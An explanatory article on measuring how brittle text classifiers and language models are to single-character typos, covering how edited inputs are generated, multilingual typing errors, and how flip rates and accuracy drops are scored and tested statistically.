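# Single-character tests of text models: how they measure brittleness, and what they miss

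## What a single-character test is

A single-character test checks whether a text classifier or a language model gives the same answer after one letter of its input changes. The tester runs the model on the original text (the clean input), introduces a one-letter misspelling in one word, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Repeating this over a few hundred texts gives a flip rate, the share of inputs whose output changed. Developers use it as a quick estimate of how brittle a model is.

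Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, give an example from sentiment classification, the task of labelling a text as favourable or unfavourable. Their classifier labelled the one-line film review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive. Swapping two neighbouring letters, so that "beautiful" became "beuatiful", turned the label negative, as did dropping the "o" from "downbeat". A program found each misspelling by trying the permitted edits until one flipped the label. The example therefore shows that such an edit exists for this review, but not how often a careless typist would make it.

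A text classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. A chatbot uses those probabilities to pick the tokens of its reply one after another. Free-form replies are hard to compare, so testers prefer questions that lead to a short final answer, such as a yes or no, a multiple-choice option or a number. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, extracts only the final number from a model's answer to a school mathematics problem.

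A token is a piece of text that a model reads as one unit, and the tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens. Most tokens are whole short words or parts of longer ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that models don't use whole words alone because the number of possible words is unlimited. Shakespeare's works contain about 31,000 distinct words, while a trillion-word collection from Google contains 13 million, excluding those that occur fewer than 40 times. No vocabulary could hold every word, so models use smaller pieces that can combine into unfamiliar words. A misspelling is usually an unfamiliar word, and the tokeniser tends to break it into several unusual pieces (fragmentation). This is why a character edit disturbs the token sequence several times as much as a word edit in the measurements reported in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*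 (2026).

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) defines a robust system as one that performs consistently when a change to the input should not affect the output, and responds correctly when it should. A single-character test covers only the consistency part. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) uses "brittle" in the opposite sense, for translation systems that falter on noisy text that people read without trouble. Both terms need to refer to a specific kind of change, since a model can be robust to swapped letters but brittle to synonyms.

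### The four edits

An edit is one change to the characters of an input. The usual list has four kinds of edit, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) traces to older work on spelling correction. The table shows each kind applied to the word "thanks" and gives the size of the edit on two standard measures of string distance.

| Edit | Technical name | "thanks" becomes | Levenshtein distance | Damerau–Levenshtein distance |
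|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | transposition | thakns | 2 | 1 |
| Drop a letter | deletion | thaks | 1 | 1 |
| Add a letter | insertion | thanmks | 1 | 1 |
| Replace a letter | substitution | thamks | 1 | 1 |

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character additions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Swapping two neighbouring characters is not a single operation, so turning "thanks" into "thakns" takes two replacements, "n" with "k" and "k" with "n". The Damerau version adds this swap as a fourth operation and counts it as one step. This is useful in practice because Frederick Damerau, who studied the spelling errors in an information-retrieval system in 1964, attributed more than 80 per cent of them to a single slip of one of these four kinds.

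"Single-character" is therefore less precise than it sounds, because what counts as one edit depends on how the tester measures distance. A limit of Levenshtein distance 1 excludes "thakns", which swaps two letters of "thanks". A limit of 2 includes it, but also includes "planks", which no reader would take for a typo of "thanks". *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) represents every edit as letter replacements, so adding a letter takes one replacement plus more as the rest of the word shifts to the right. Counted position by position in this way, "thanmks" differs from "thanks" in three places.

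Whether edits are counted per input or per word matters at least as much as the unit of distance. In the strict sense, the test makes one edit per input, as in Pruthi and colleagues' film review. But Belinkov and Bisk make one swap in every word of four letters or more, and Zhu and colleagues change one letter in each of a chosen share of the words, from 5 to 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, a prompt of a hundred words has ten edits. Results from these two tests are still evidence of how one wrong letter affects a word, but they don't measure the effect of one wrong letter in a prompt.

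What counts as a character depends on the script. Korean writing groups its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with typing errors that change a letter within a block. A test that treats each block as one character can make such an error only by replacing the whole block.

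### Why the answer should stay the same

The test depends on the edit leaving the meaning intact for a human reader, so that the right answer is the same before and after. If the edit changes the meaning, a changed output may be correct.

For ordinary English prose the assumption holds up well. Belinkov and Bisk cite psychological studies of reading, including one by Rayner and colleagues in which jumbled letters slowed readers by only 11 per cent, and one by McCusker and colleagues in which readers often failed to notice swapped letters. They warn that most of this research concerns English. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their own edits by asking crowd workers to sort news items into four topics. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49 per cent on clean items and 85.71 per cent on items whose edits had fooled a classifier. The method could edit up to a tenth of the characters in a text,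 so a single edit should presumably hinder a reader less.

Researchers disagree about whether a test should leave the first and last letters of a word unchanged. Pruthi and colleagues edit only the inner letters, based on the finding that people can read words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last stay in place. They also leave alone very common words and words of fewer than four letters. Belinkov and Bisk knew of no evidence that the first and last letters have to stay fixed, though their own swaps don't move them either. Keeping these letters fixed is an easy precaution, and a sensible one for a test whose results depend on readers not being misled.

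A single-character edit can turn one word into another. Swapping two inner letters turns "complaint" into "compliant", and dropping one turns "friend" into "fiend". Ebrahimi and colleagues avoid this by allowing a character change only if the resulting word is absent from the vocabulary. Digits are a greater risk, since a wrong digit turns an arithmetic problem into a different one. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves numbers unchanged. The study also used a language model to judge whether each edited question kept its meaning, then recomputed the loss of accuracy on the questions that passed. For slips onto a neighbouring key, the relative loss went from 5.0 to 4.6 per cent. If the model's judgments are reliable, altered meaning accounts for little of the loss.

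The test also needs a task in which an edit or two does not change the right label, which is why Pruthi and colleagues picked sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. In proofreading, where the job is to find the misspelling, a new typo should change the output, so a model that worked properly would score badly.

Given the assumption, the single-character test is a case of an invariance test: change an input in a way that should not matter and expect the same output. The term comes from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who adapted the idea from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where the tester checks a relation between two outputs because the correct output is hard to come by. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the clean input and *x′* for the edited one. The model passes on that input when

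*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*).

An invariance test doesn't use correct labels, so it can run on any raw text. An accuracy test needs them because it compares *f*(*x*) with an answer that a person has supplied and checked, which is expensive. Ribeiro and colleagues ran their invariance tests on unlabelled tweets to airlines, which are about as close to customer-service messages as public data gets.

A single-character test checks whether a model's answer stays the same when one character of the input changes, not whether the answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times passes, and a classifier that outputs "positive" for every text has a flip rate of zero. A model whose answer goes from wrong to right after the edit fails. The flip rate can therefore make a useless model look excellent unless it is reported alongside clean accuracy, the share of unedited inputs the model gets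 right.

### Typing errors and deliberate attacks

People run single-character tests to find out how much ordinary typing errors damage a model's answers and how well the model holds up against someone trying to make it fail. The tests are much better evidence about typing errors than about deliberate attacks.

The results of a single-character test depend on how the tester picks the edit. In a random-edit test, the place and kind of edit are random, roughly like a hurried typist's errors. In a chosen-edit attack, a program searches the allowed edits for one that makes the model fail. Suppose every review in a test set permits 300 different edits, and three of them flip the label. A random-edit test that makes one edit per review will report a flip rate of about 1 per cent. An attacker who can try all 300 edits will succeed on every review with the same model, which can't be inferred from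 the 1 per cent figure.

Whether random edits or deliberate attacks matter more depends on who is typing. Moradi and Samwald set attacks aside as worst cases that seldom occur in practice, which seems fair for a search box or a homework helper. Hu and colleagues describe their typing errors as "not adversarial attacks". Pruthi and colleagues start from spam, where senders have long misspelled words on purpose to get past filters while keeping the message readable. Spam filters and moderation systems routinely face attackers, so a random-edit test provides very little information about the traffic they are meant to stop.

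Random edits are also only a rough model of honest mistakes. The corrections that Belinkov and Bisk collected from the edit history of French Wikipedia mostly involved accents, words that sound alike and verb endings, and randomly swapping letters rarely produces such errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) trains models on artificial letter noise but reserves natural misspellings for the test, as a better sample of what a deployed system will meet. Hu and colleagues model some real mistakes by simulating typing slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key or hitting a key twice. As a control that doesn't represent any human error, they also replace characters with arbitrary letters, and this reduced the models' accuracy slightly more than the neighbouring-key slips did. A test built on arbitrary letters may therefore slightly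 exaggerate the harm of real typing errors, while missing mistakes that come from not knowing how to spell.

### From translation systems to language models

The modern line of work began in machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk showed that one letter swap in each longer word cut a French-to-English system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 42.54 to 10.52. In 2018, HotFlip used a classifier's own gradients to estimate which letter change would do the most damage, rather than choosing at random. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a news item about Soweto from "World", at 57 per cent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95 per cent. DeepWordBug, from the same year, damaged text classifiers with small character edits and without access to their internals. CheckList, the method and software that Ribeiro and colleagues released in 2020, included typos in a wider set of tests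 that also covers negation, names, the order of events and more. After large language models arrived, PromptRobust tested typing errors in prompts, and Gan and colleagues (2024) tested them in reasoning problems. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported tests of keyboard slips and letter swaps on four open-weight models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and Hu and colleagues compared typed errors with dictation errors. The newest tests go beyond English keyboards to Korean jamo and to the mistakes that arise in Japanese when input software converts keystrokes into characters.

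## How to make the edited inputs

A short program can make the edited inputs. It edits each clean input and stores the result next to the original. Most of its choices are random, but the tester sets the limits (which words, which letters, how many edits), and those limits can change the flip rate considerably. The outline below is for the strict version of the test, with one edit per input.

```
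set the random seed s
for each clean input x:
    W = the eligible words of x
    repeat up to 50 times, while W is not empty:
        w  = a random word from W
        k  = a random kind of edit (swap, drop, add, replace)
        p  = a random position in w where k is allowed
        w2 = w after edit k at position p
        if w2 differs from w and w2 is not in the word list:
            x2 = x with w2 in place of w
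            store x, x2, w, w2, k, p, s
            go on to the next input
    record x as skipped, with the reason
```

Suppose the tester allows only swaps of inner letters in words of four letters or more. In the message "The delivery arrived late and the box was damaged", the eligible words are "delivery", "arrived", "late" and "damaged". If the program picks "damaged" and swaps its third and fourth letters, the message ends in "daamged". If it picks "arrived" and swaps the two r's, the text doesn't change, so the program has to detect this and pick again. Otherwise the unchanged message would count as a case where the model withstood an edit.

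The stored pairs are more useful than the seed because anyone can run them on a new model, whereas a seed reproduces the edits only with the same program, random-number generator and word list. Changing the seed does show how much the results depend on the random choice of edits. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, making new edits with two more seeds changed each model's average accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points, and accuracy in any single condition by at most 0.57. But that test has 35,030 questions. In a test of 200 inputs, one changed answer moves the flip rate by half a percentage point, so a small test needs several seeds.

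### Choosing the inputs and the words

The inputs should resemble the text that the model will receive in use. They can contain misspellings, since real text usually does. An edit can fix an existing typo, for example by changing "recieve" to "receive". The word-list check in the outline rejects that edit because the result is a correct word.

Eligibility rules decide which words the program may edit. The most common rule is a minimum word length, which has to cover every kind of edit. Moradi and Samwald require three letters before they add or drop one, but state no minimum for replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, which would let "is" become "us". Many testers also exclude function words such as "the" and "of" because they consider edits there wasted. Allowing edits to any word is closer to how people mistype, while restricting edits to content words (nouns, adjectives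 and the like) should make the test more sensitive. Two early studies examined this choice and got different results. The models they tested are long outdated, but the study designs are still instructive.

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) tests models that classify whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the spelling test, the researchers edited one word of the hypothesis and left the premise unchanged. They either swapped two neighbouring letters ("teh") or replaced a letter with the one next to it on an English keyboard. With one typo, the accuracy of a model built from stacked recurrent networks fell from 74.2 to 51.1 per cent, while that of a model that also read words letter by letter fell from 73.7 to 68.3 per cent.

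Naik and colleagues then edited only function words, and separately only content words, and compared four models. Accuracy differed by less than two points between the two sets, and neither set was consistently harder. Swaps and keyboard slips also lowered accuracy about equally for three of the models, but swaps lowered the weakest model's accuracy by nearly five points more than slips did. Naik and colleagues attributed the similarity between the edits to how most of these models stored words, which made any misspelling an unknown word, whichever letter was wrong. That explanation doesn't apply to models that split a misspelling into pieces, because the pieces depend on which letter is wrong.

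For all four models, the headline results of the spelling test equal the content-word results to the decimal, although Naik and colleagues' paper describes the edited word as randomly chosen. The headline test may therefore have left function words unedited. Naik and colleagues released their edited sentences, so others could reuse them even though the selection rule is unclear. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested three newer models on them. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa lost between 4.7 and 6.5 points, according to the paper's table of results.

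Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) found in *Adv-BERT* that the effect of a typo depends heavily on which word contains it. They ranked the words in each sentence by gradient, which measures how much a small change in the model's internal representation of a word would affect the model's error. They call the words with large gradients, which the model relies on most, informative. BERT, a Google language model they had adapted to label film reviews as positive or negative, got 92.9 per cent of the unedited sentences right. Accuracy fell to 69.0 per cent with a typo in the most informative word, 86.1 per cent with one in a random word, and 91.7 per cent with one in the least informative word.

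The two findings are compatible because Naik and colleagues sorted words by grammar, while Sun and colleagues sorted them by their effect on one model. A noun may be a name that has no bearing on the answer. Sun and colleagues' figures also come from a harsher test than random editing, because the published algorithm tries the possible typos of the selected word one by one until the label changes. Choosing at random among all reasonably long words is the better default for a plain estimate of the damage from typing errors. If the program records the edited word, the tester can sort the results by word type afterwards.

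Sun and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. With one typo per sentence, readers noticed it in about 16 of 100 sentences when it was in the most informative word and about 20 when it was in the least informative. With five typos, the figures were about 19 and 41. How easily people notice a typo is a poor guide to how much damage it does. For example, readers easily see the error in "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", but it left BERT's answer unchanged.

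### Choosing the letter

Pruthi and colleagues leave a word's first and last letters unchanged, which keeps the word easy to read but limits the variety of edits. The rule excludes the mistakes typists make in first and last letters, and it allows only one swap in a four-letter word such as "late", which becomes "ltae".

The outline picks a word first and then a place within it, so the single swap in "late" comes up about one time in four, and each of the five swaps in "delivery" about one time in twenty. Picking a letter from the whole text instead edits long words more often, which is closer to real typing if every keystroke is equally likely to be a slip.

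When the program adds or replaces a letter, it can choose from the whole alphabet or only from the keys next to the correct one. Using the whole alphabet is simpler because it needs no keyboard map. Neighbouring keys give typos that look more real, but they depend on the keyboard layout. The key between "t" and "u" is "y" on an English layout and "z" on a German one. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) therefore builds its typos from the layout used for each language. The tester also has to decide whether digits count as neighbours. Sun and colleagues counted them, and their keyboard typos include "9wn" for "own". Keyboard typos did the most damage of the six kinds they tried, which they attribute to the rarity of such strings. A map without digits would presumably give a milder test.

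### How many edits: the dose

One edit changes 10 per cent of the words in a ten-word sentence but only 0.2 per cent of those in a 500-word prompt, where the edited word may well be irrelevant to the answer. The same model can therefore look much less brittle on long inputs than on short ones. A flip rate means little unless readers know how much of the input was edited, so testers should report both the number of edits and the share of words edited.

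A fixed number of edits suits short messages of similar length. Editing a fixed share of the words makes long and short inputs more comparable, but even 5 per cent, the lowest rate that Zhu and colleagues use, puts 25 typos into a 500-word prompt. In a ten-word question, 5 per cent is only half a word, so testers usually set a minimum of one edit, which doubles the rate to 10 per cent.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) sets no minimum number of typos. It draws the number from a binomial distribution, as if tossing a weighted coin for each token that could receive one. With 20 such tokens and a 5 per cent chance each, the probability of no typo is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Unedited inputs are harmless in a graph of accuracy against noise, but in a flip rate they would count as stable only because nobody had edited them.

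The effect of one edit isn't a safe guide to the effect of several. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, the first edit caused most of the drop. When BERT sorted questions by type, it lost 15.8 points on average with one character edit and 18.3 with up to four. When Sun and colleagues put typos into random words of film reviews, each further typo did about as much damage as the one before, and accuracy fell from 86.1 per cent with one typo to 67.1 with four and 39.3 with ten. The last figure is well below the 50 per cent or so that guessing would give, which reflects how their algorithm keeps trying typos until the model is wrong.

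### Edits that change the meaning

One character can be enough to change the right answer, as these examples show.

| Text | Before | After | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | "the form arrived" | "the from arrived" | Reject results that are in a word list |
| Number | "Tom has 15 apples" | "Tom has 51 apples" | Leave anything with a digit alone |
| Name | "exports from Iran" | "exports from Iraq" | Leave names alone, or add names to the list |
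| Negation | "this is not safe" | "this is now safe" | Leave negations alone; use the word list |
| Code in C | `if (x == 1)` | `if (x = 1)` | Leave code alone |

The edit in the last row turns a comparison into an assignment, and the program will usually still run. Among the other edits, "The from arrived" is odd enough for most readers to see the mistake, but nobody who sees only "this is now safe" can tell that a typo has reversed its meaning.

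A word list catches most such cases in English and takes almost no effort to use, but it also removes some errors that people really make. *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates altered prompts, offers real-word errors as a separate type of edit because a model may take the wrong word at face value. It lists the loss of the apostrophe in "it's" among the most common of these errors. A tester who cares about them can put them in a separate group, with separately checked answers, so they don't distort the flip rate for ordinary misspellings.

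The list misses some edits. Dropping the "o" from "hypotension" (low blood pressure) gives "hyptension", which is not a word, but a hurried reader could take it for "hypertension", the opposite condition. Only people can find such cases reliably, and a sample of a hundred pairs is a reasonable start. The best check is to show readers only the edited text, ask them for the answer, and compare it with the answer to the clean text. *Brittlebench* (2026), a framework for measuring how sensitive models are to changes in a prompt, treats an edit as preserving the meaning if the expected answer stays the same. Its validation study concentrates on the four kinds of edit most likely to fail, including typos.

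Moradi and Samwald had 20 people compare edited texts with the originals and judge whether the edited text was understandable and still meant the same. On average, 94 per cent of the samples passed. The samples had up to three edits each and included repeated words and changed verb forms, so the figure isn't specific to single-letter edits. It is also probably too high, because readers who can see the original know what a typo was meant to be. Even so, if 6 per cent of the edits spoil the meaning, a flip rate of 3 per cent might consist entirely of reasonable changes of answer.

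### Which part of a prompt to edit

A classifier usually gets one text, but a language model gets a prompt, which may contain an instruction, a few worked examples, the question and a list of answer options. A typo tests something different in each part of the prompt.

Most studies edit the question, because that is the part a user types. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* leaves the instruction, the five worked examples and the answer options unedited. The Korean study also leaves the options unedited, so that a wrong answer reflects trouble understanding the question rather than matching the answer to an option. If an edited option reads "Cnaberra" and the model replies "Canberra", a scoring program that looks for the exact text will mark a correct answer wrong.

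Editing the instruction tests whether the model still performs the right task. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, argue that researchers have neglected this case in favour of edits to the data, and report that small edits to the characters or words of an instruction lower performance substantially. When a thousand questions share one instruction, a typo in it tests only one edit, rather than the thousand different edits that come from putting a typo in each question. The result may then depend entirely on whether the typo hit "sentiment" or "please". Making many edited versions of the instruction and reporting the spread of results addresses this problem.

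Putting typos in the worked examples tests whether the model can still learn the task from them, which matters to developers who paste real customer messages into their prompts. Clean examples don't seem to protect the model against a typo in the question. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* covers 18 openly available models and reports that adding more examples did not make them more robust.

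Some text should stay unedited in every version of the test. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* does not edit system prompts or answer-format markers. In programming tasks, it edits only the docstring, which describes in ordinary language what the code should do. A typo in the code itself could make the program invalid, and the test would measure the effect of broken syntax.

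### Japanese and Korean typing errors

One wrong keystroke usually changes one visible letter in English, but in Japanese it can change the whole word. Most people type Japanese in Roman letters, which a program called an input method editor (IME) converts first into syllable signs and then, where appropriate, into Chinese characters. The keystrokes "sanka" give 参加, "participation". A typist who swaps the last two letters and types "sanak" may get 三亜k, which means nothing. That one swap on the keyboard replaces two visible characters and adds a third, so a program that edits only visible characters would be unlikely to produce this error.

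The Japanese study therefore introduced errors at the stage where typists make them. It converted part of the question into Roman letters, exchanged two letters or replaced one, and converted the result back. The exchanged letters did not have to be adjacent, so this edit is rougher than an ordinary swap. The study edited 10 per cent of the eligible characters or words, with at least one error per question. Across eleven models and 384 questions, average accuracy fell from 60.9 per cent to 56.2 per cent with exchanged letters and 54.2 per cent with replaced letters.

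An IME can also produce the wrong word when the typist makes no mistake. "Sanka" is also the reading of 酸化, "oxidation", so someone who accepts the wrong suggestion writes a correctly spelled word with an unrelated meaning. By the standards of an English test, this is the worst kind of edit, but average accuracy dropped by only 0.4 points. One model still answered correctly when a question about game consoles began with "original sin" instead of "currently", which sounds the same in Japanese. The surrounding text probably made up for the wrong word. The size of the drop calls for some caution, though, because the program could replace only words on a prepared list of sound-alikes and left questions without any of them unchanged.

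In Korean, a typo in a single jamo (letter) either turns its syllable block into a different valid syllable or breaks it into loose letters. For example, dropping the last letter of the first block in *gamgi*, "a cold", gives *gagi*, which can mean "going". A check for malformed syllables will miss this error, so the word list has to contain whole words.

The five kinds of error in the Korean study covered 96.2 per cent of the 729,755 real errors in a public collection. Among keyboard errors, 43.5 per cent involved a missing space and only 3.9 per cent involved letters in the wrong order, but the rarer kind did more damage. One of the models, EXAONE-3.5 with 7.8 billion parameters, answered 47.2 per cent of the clean questions correctly, 46.9 per cent with missing spaces and 41.4 per cent with letters out of order, averaged over doses from 5 to 25 per cent. A test that draws every kind of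 error equally often would therefore give the rare, harmful kind far too much weight. To estimate what Korean users will experience, a tester should draw each kind as often as people make it, or report the kinds separately.

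## How to score the test

The tester scores each edited input by comparing the model's answer with the one it gave to the clean original. Suppose a test has 400 inputs with known correct answers, and the model gets 360 right before the edit and 348 after it. Each input falls into one of five groups.

| Before the edit | After the edit | Inputs | Flip? | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 340 | No | None |
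| Right | Wrong | 20 | Yes | Loss |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | Yes | Gain |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 4 | Yes | None |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 28 | No | None |

### Flip rate and accuracy drop

Write *N* for the number of inputs, *b* for those that go from right to wrong, *c* for those that go from wrong to right, and *w* for those that go from one wrong answer to another. Then

flip rate = (*b* + *c* + *w*) / *N* = (20 + 8 + 4) / 400 = 8 per cent

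accuracy drop = (*b* − *c*) / *N* = (20 − 8) / 400 = 3 percentage points.

The flip rate measures how often a typo changes the user's answer, while the accuracy drop measures how much worse the answers get overall. The accuracy drop is smaller because the eight answers that changed from wrong to right cancel eight that changed from right to wrong, and because a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy.

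The tester can also calculate the flip rate among inputs the model answered correctly before the edit, here 20 out of 360, or 5.6 per cent. Attack success rate uses the same denominator. The model answered 340 inputs correctly both before and after the edit, or 85 per cent of the total. This is its robust accuracy if the tester tries only one edit per input.

Gains on some questions can almost completely cancel losses on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put strings of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The accuracy of Grok 4.20, run without reasoning, rose by 0.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but its success rate on individual questions changed by 5.4 points on average, after a correction for random variation. In a related analysis of GPT-5.4, success rates tended to change more on questions where the model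 was already unsure, but its uncertainty barely predicted whether they would rise or fall. Made-up words are a different disturbance from a typo, but accuracy can hide the effects of typos in the same way.

Published scores often follow other definitions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) counts a flip only when an answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which would make the flip rate in the example 7 per cent. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) divides the drop by the clean score and subtracts the result from 1, so the example would score 1 − 3/90, or about 0.97. Scores can exceed 1 because gains can outnumber losses. GPT-2 scored 1.01 at detecting paraphrases after the researchers swapped words in the text. *Brittlebench* reports the largest drop within a group of edits,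 so if four kinds of edit lower the score by 1, 2, 3 and 5 points, its figure is 5.

A model's accuracy before and after an edit sets limits on the flip rate but doesn't determine it. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, letter swaps reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.2 to 78.3 per cent, so at least 13.9 per cent of its answers changed. The figure could be as high as 29.5 per cent if every review BERT first got wrong was classified correctly after the swap.

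### Whether the drop could be chance

A loss of 12 correct answers in 400 could be luck. Estimates of the uncertainty should account for the model answering the same inputs both times, since most inputs that are hard before the edit are hard after it. Treating 90 and 87 per cent as results from two separate sets of inputs gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −1.4 to 7.4 points for the drop, which is no clear sign of harm. For typical benchmark figures, Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the overlap makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

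McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, avoids the problem by using only the inputs whose score changed. In the example these are the 20 losses and the 8 gains. If typos did no net harm, each of the 28 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact two-sided test adds up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as 20 to 8:

*p* = 2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 8)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.036,

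where C(28, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* inputs out of 28. If typos made no difference to accuracy, a split this uneven would turn up in about one test in 28. That is statistically significant by the usual 5 per cent standard, though not by much.

McNemar's original formula, (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), is an approximation and gives a *p* of 0.023 here. The exact version is safer when few answers change. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version that tests only for harm, which halves the exact figure to 0.018. A tester who prefers the one-sided version should choose it before seeing the results.

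The number of inputs that don't change has no effect on *p*. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on 20 problems. One method fixes eight of the other's errors and introduces one, and the eleven problems on which they agree don't affect the result. The exact *p* for a split of 8 to 1 is 0.039, almost the same as for 20 to 8.

A drop of a given size is harder to confirm when many answers change in both directions. A net drop of 12 from 14 losses and 2 gains has a *p*-value of 0.004, while the same drop from 44 losses and 32 gains has a *p*-value of about 0.2. For this reason, Kübler and colleagues say there is no general answer to how many inputs it takes to detect a given drop.

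A *p*-value doesn't give the size of the harm, so the tester should report an interval as well. For paired results, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the drop is

(*b* − *c*) / *N* ± 1.96 × √[(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)² / *N*] / *N*,

which comes to 0.4 to 5.6 points in the example. The typos probably did some harm, but it could be slight or nearly twice the measured drop. Neither calculation is valid for the worst of several kinds of edit, picked after the event, because the largest of several chance differences will often look significant.

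### How precise a flip rate is

The textbook 95 per cent interval for a proportion *p̂*, such as the flip rate, is *p̂* ± 1.96 × √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *N*]. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 questions, it contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays accurate in small samples, or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is 5.7 to 11.1 per cent for 32 flips in 400 inputs, and 3.6 to 8.4 per cent for the 20 flips among the 360 inputs first answered correctly.

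The Python library SciPy can do both this calculation and the exact McNemar test:

```
from scipy.stats import binomtest

binomtest(8, 28).pvalue                            # 0.036
binomtest(32, 400).proportion_ci(method="wilson")  # 0.057 to 0.111
```

The textbook formula fails when nothing flips. If none of 50 answers change, *p̂* is zero and the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true flip rate must be zero. It is better to find the highest true flip rate that could plausibly produce this result. A model with a true flip rate of *r* has a probability of (1 − *r*)⁵⁰ of showing no flips in 50 inputs. This probability falls to 5 per cent when *r* is 5.8 per cent, so 0 flips in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of inputs approximates this limit. With no flips in 400, the limit is about 0.75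 per cent. These limits are one-sided, and the upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval for 0 in 50 is slightly higher, at 7.1 per cent.

Distinguishing a flip rate of 5 per cent from one of 8 per cent takes more inputs than many testers expect. The table shows roughly how many inputs are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

| Comparison | Inputs needed |
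|---|---|
| One model with a true rate of 8 per cent, against a fixed limit of 5 per cent | 480 |
| Two models, each tested on its own inputs | 1,060 per model |
| Two models tested on the same edited inputs, where half of the steadier model's flips are also flips for the other | 700 |

Testing both models on the same stored inputs is fairer and reduces the number of inputs needed to compare them. The size of the reduction depends on how many flips the models share, which the tester won't know in advance. If one model's flips are unrelated to the other's, the tester will need almost as many inputs as with separate sets.

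Editing each input several times gives a better estimate for that input, but five edits of each of 400 questions don't give 2,000 independent results, because the model's answers to some questions flip more easily than others. The simplest remedy is to calculate the share of edits that flip the answer to each question, then treat the 400 shares as the data.

### Running the unedited prompt twice

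A language model's answer can change even when the prompt doesn't, partly because chatbots normally pick tokens with some randomness by design. Testers can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, but the answers can still vary. Computers round the results of long calculations, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware, the software and even the other requests processed at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the rest of the answer.

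Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, twice on 25,282 benchmark questions with the same command. Between the runs, 1.31 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong or the reverse, while accuracy changed by only 0.02 points. Changes to the hardware or serving software that should have made no difference raised that share to between 2.4 and 2.8 per cent.

More recent measurements are similar. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, ran four model configurations twice on 6,596 versions of school mathematics problems, always picking the most probable token. Between 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of the outcomes changed between runs, about equally in both directions. Across several benchmarks and models, 0.2 to 4.9 per cent changed when the same wording was repeated, compared with up to 16.4 per cent between different wordings of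 a question. The study tested rewordings, so its figures don't show how much a typo would add to the variation between repeats.

A test of a language model needs a control, which is the share of answers that change when the same clean inputs are run twice. The flip rate after the edit should be compared with this figure. If 8 of 400 clean answers change on a rerun, the control rate is 2 per cent, and a flip rate of 8 per cent on the edited inputs clearly includes an effect of the typos. If the control rate were 7 per cent, the same 8 per cent would be almost no evidence of an effect.

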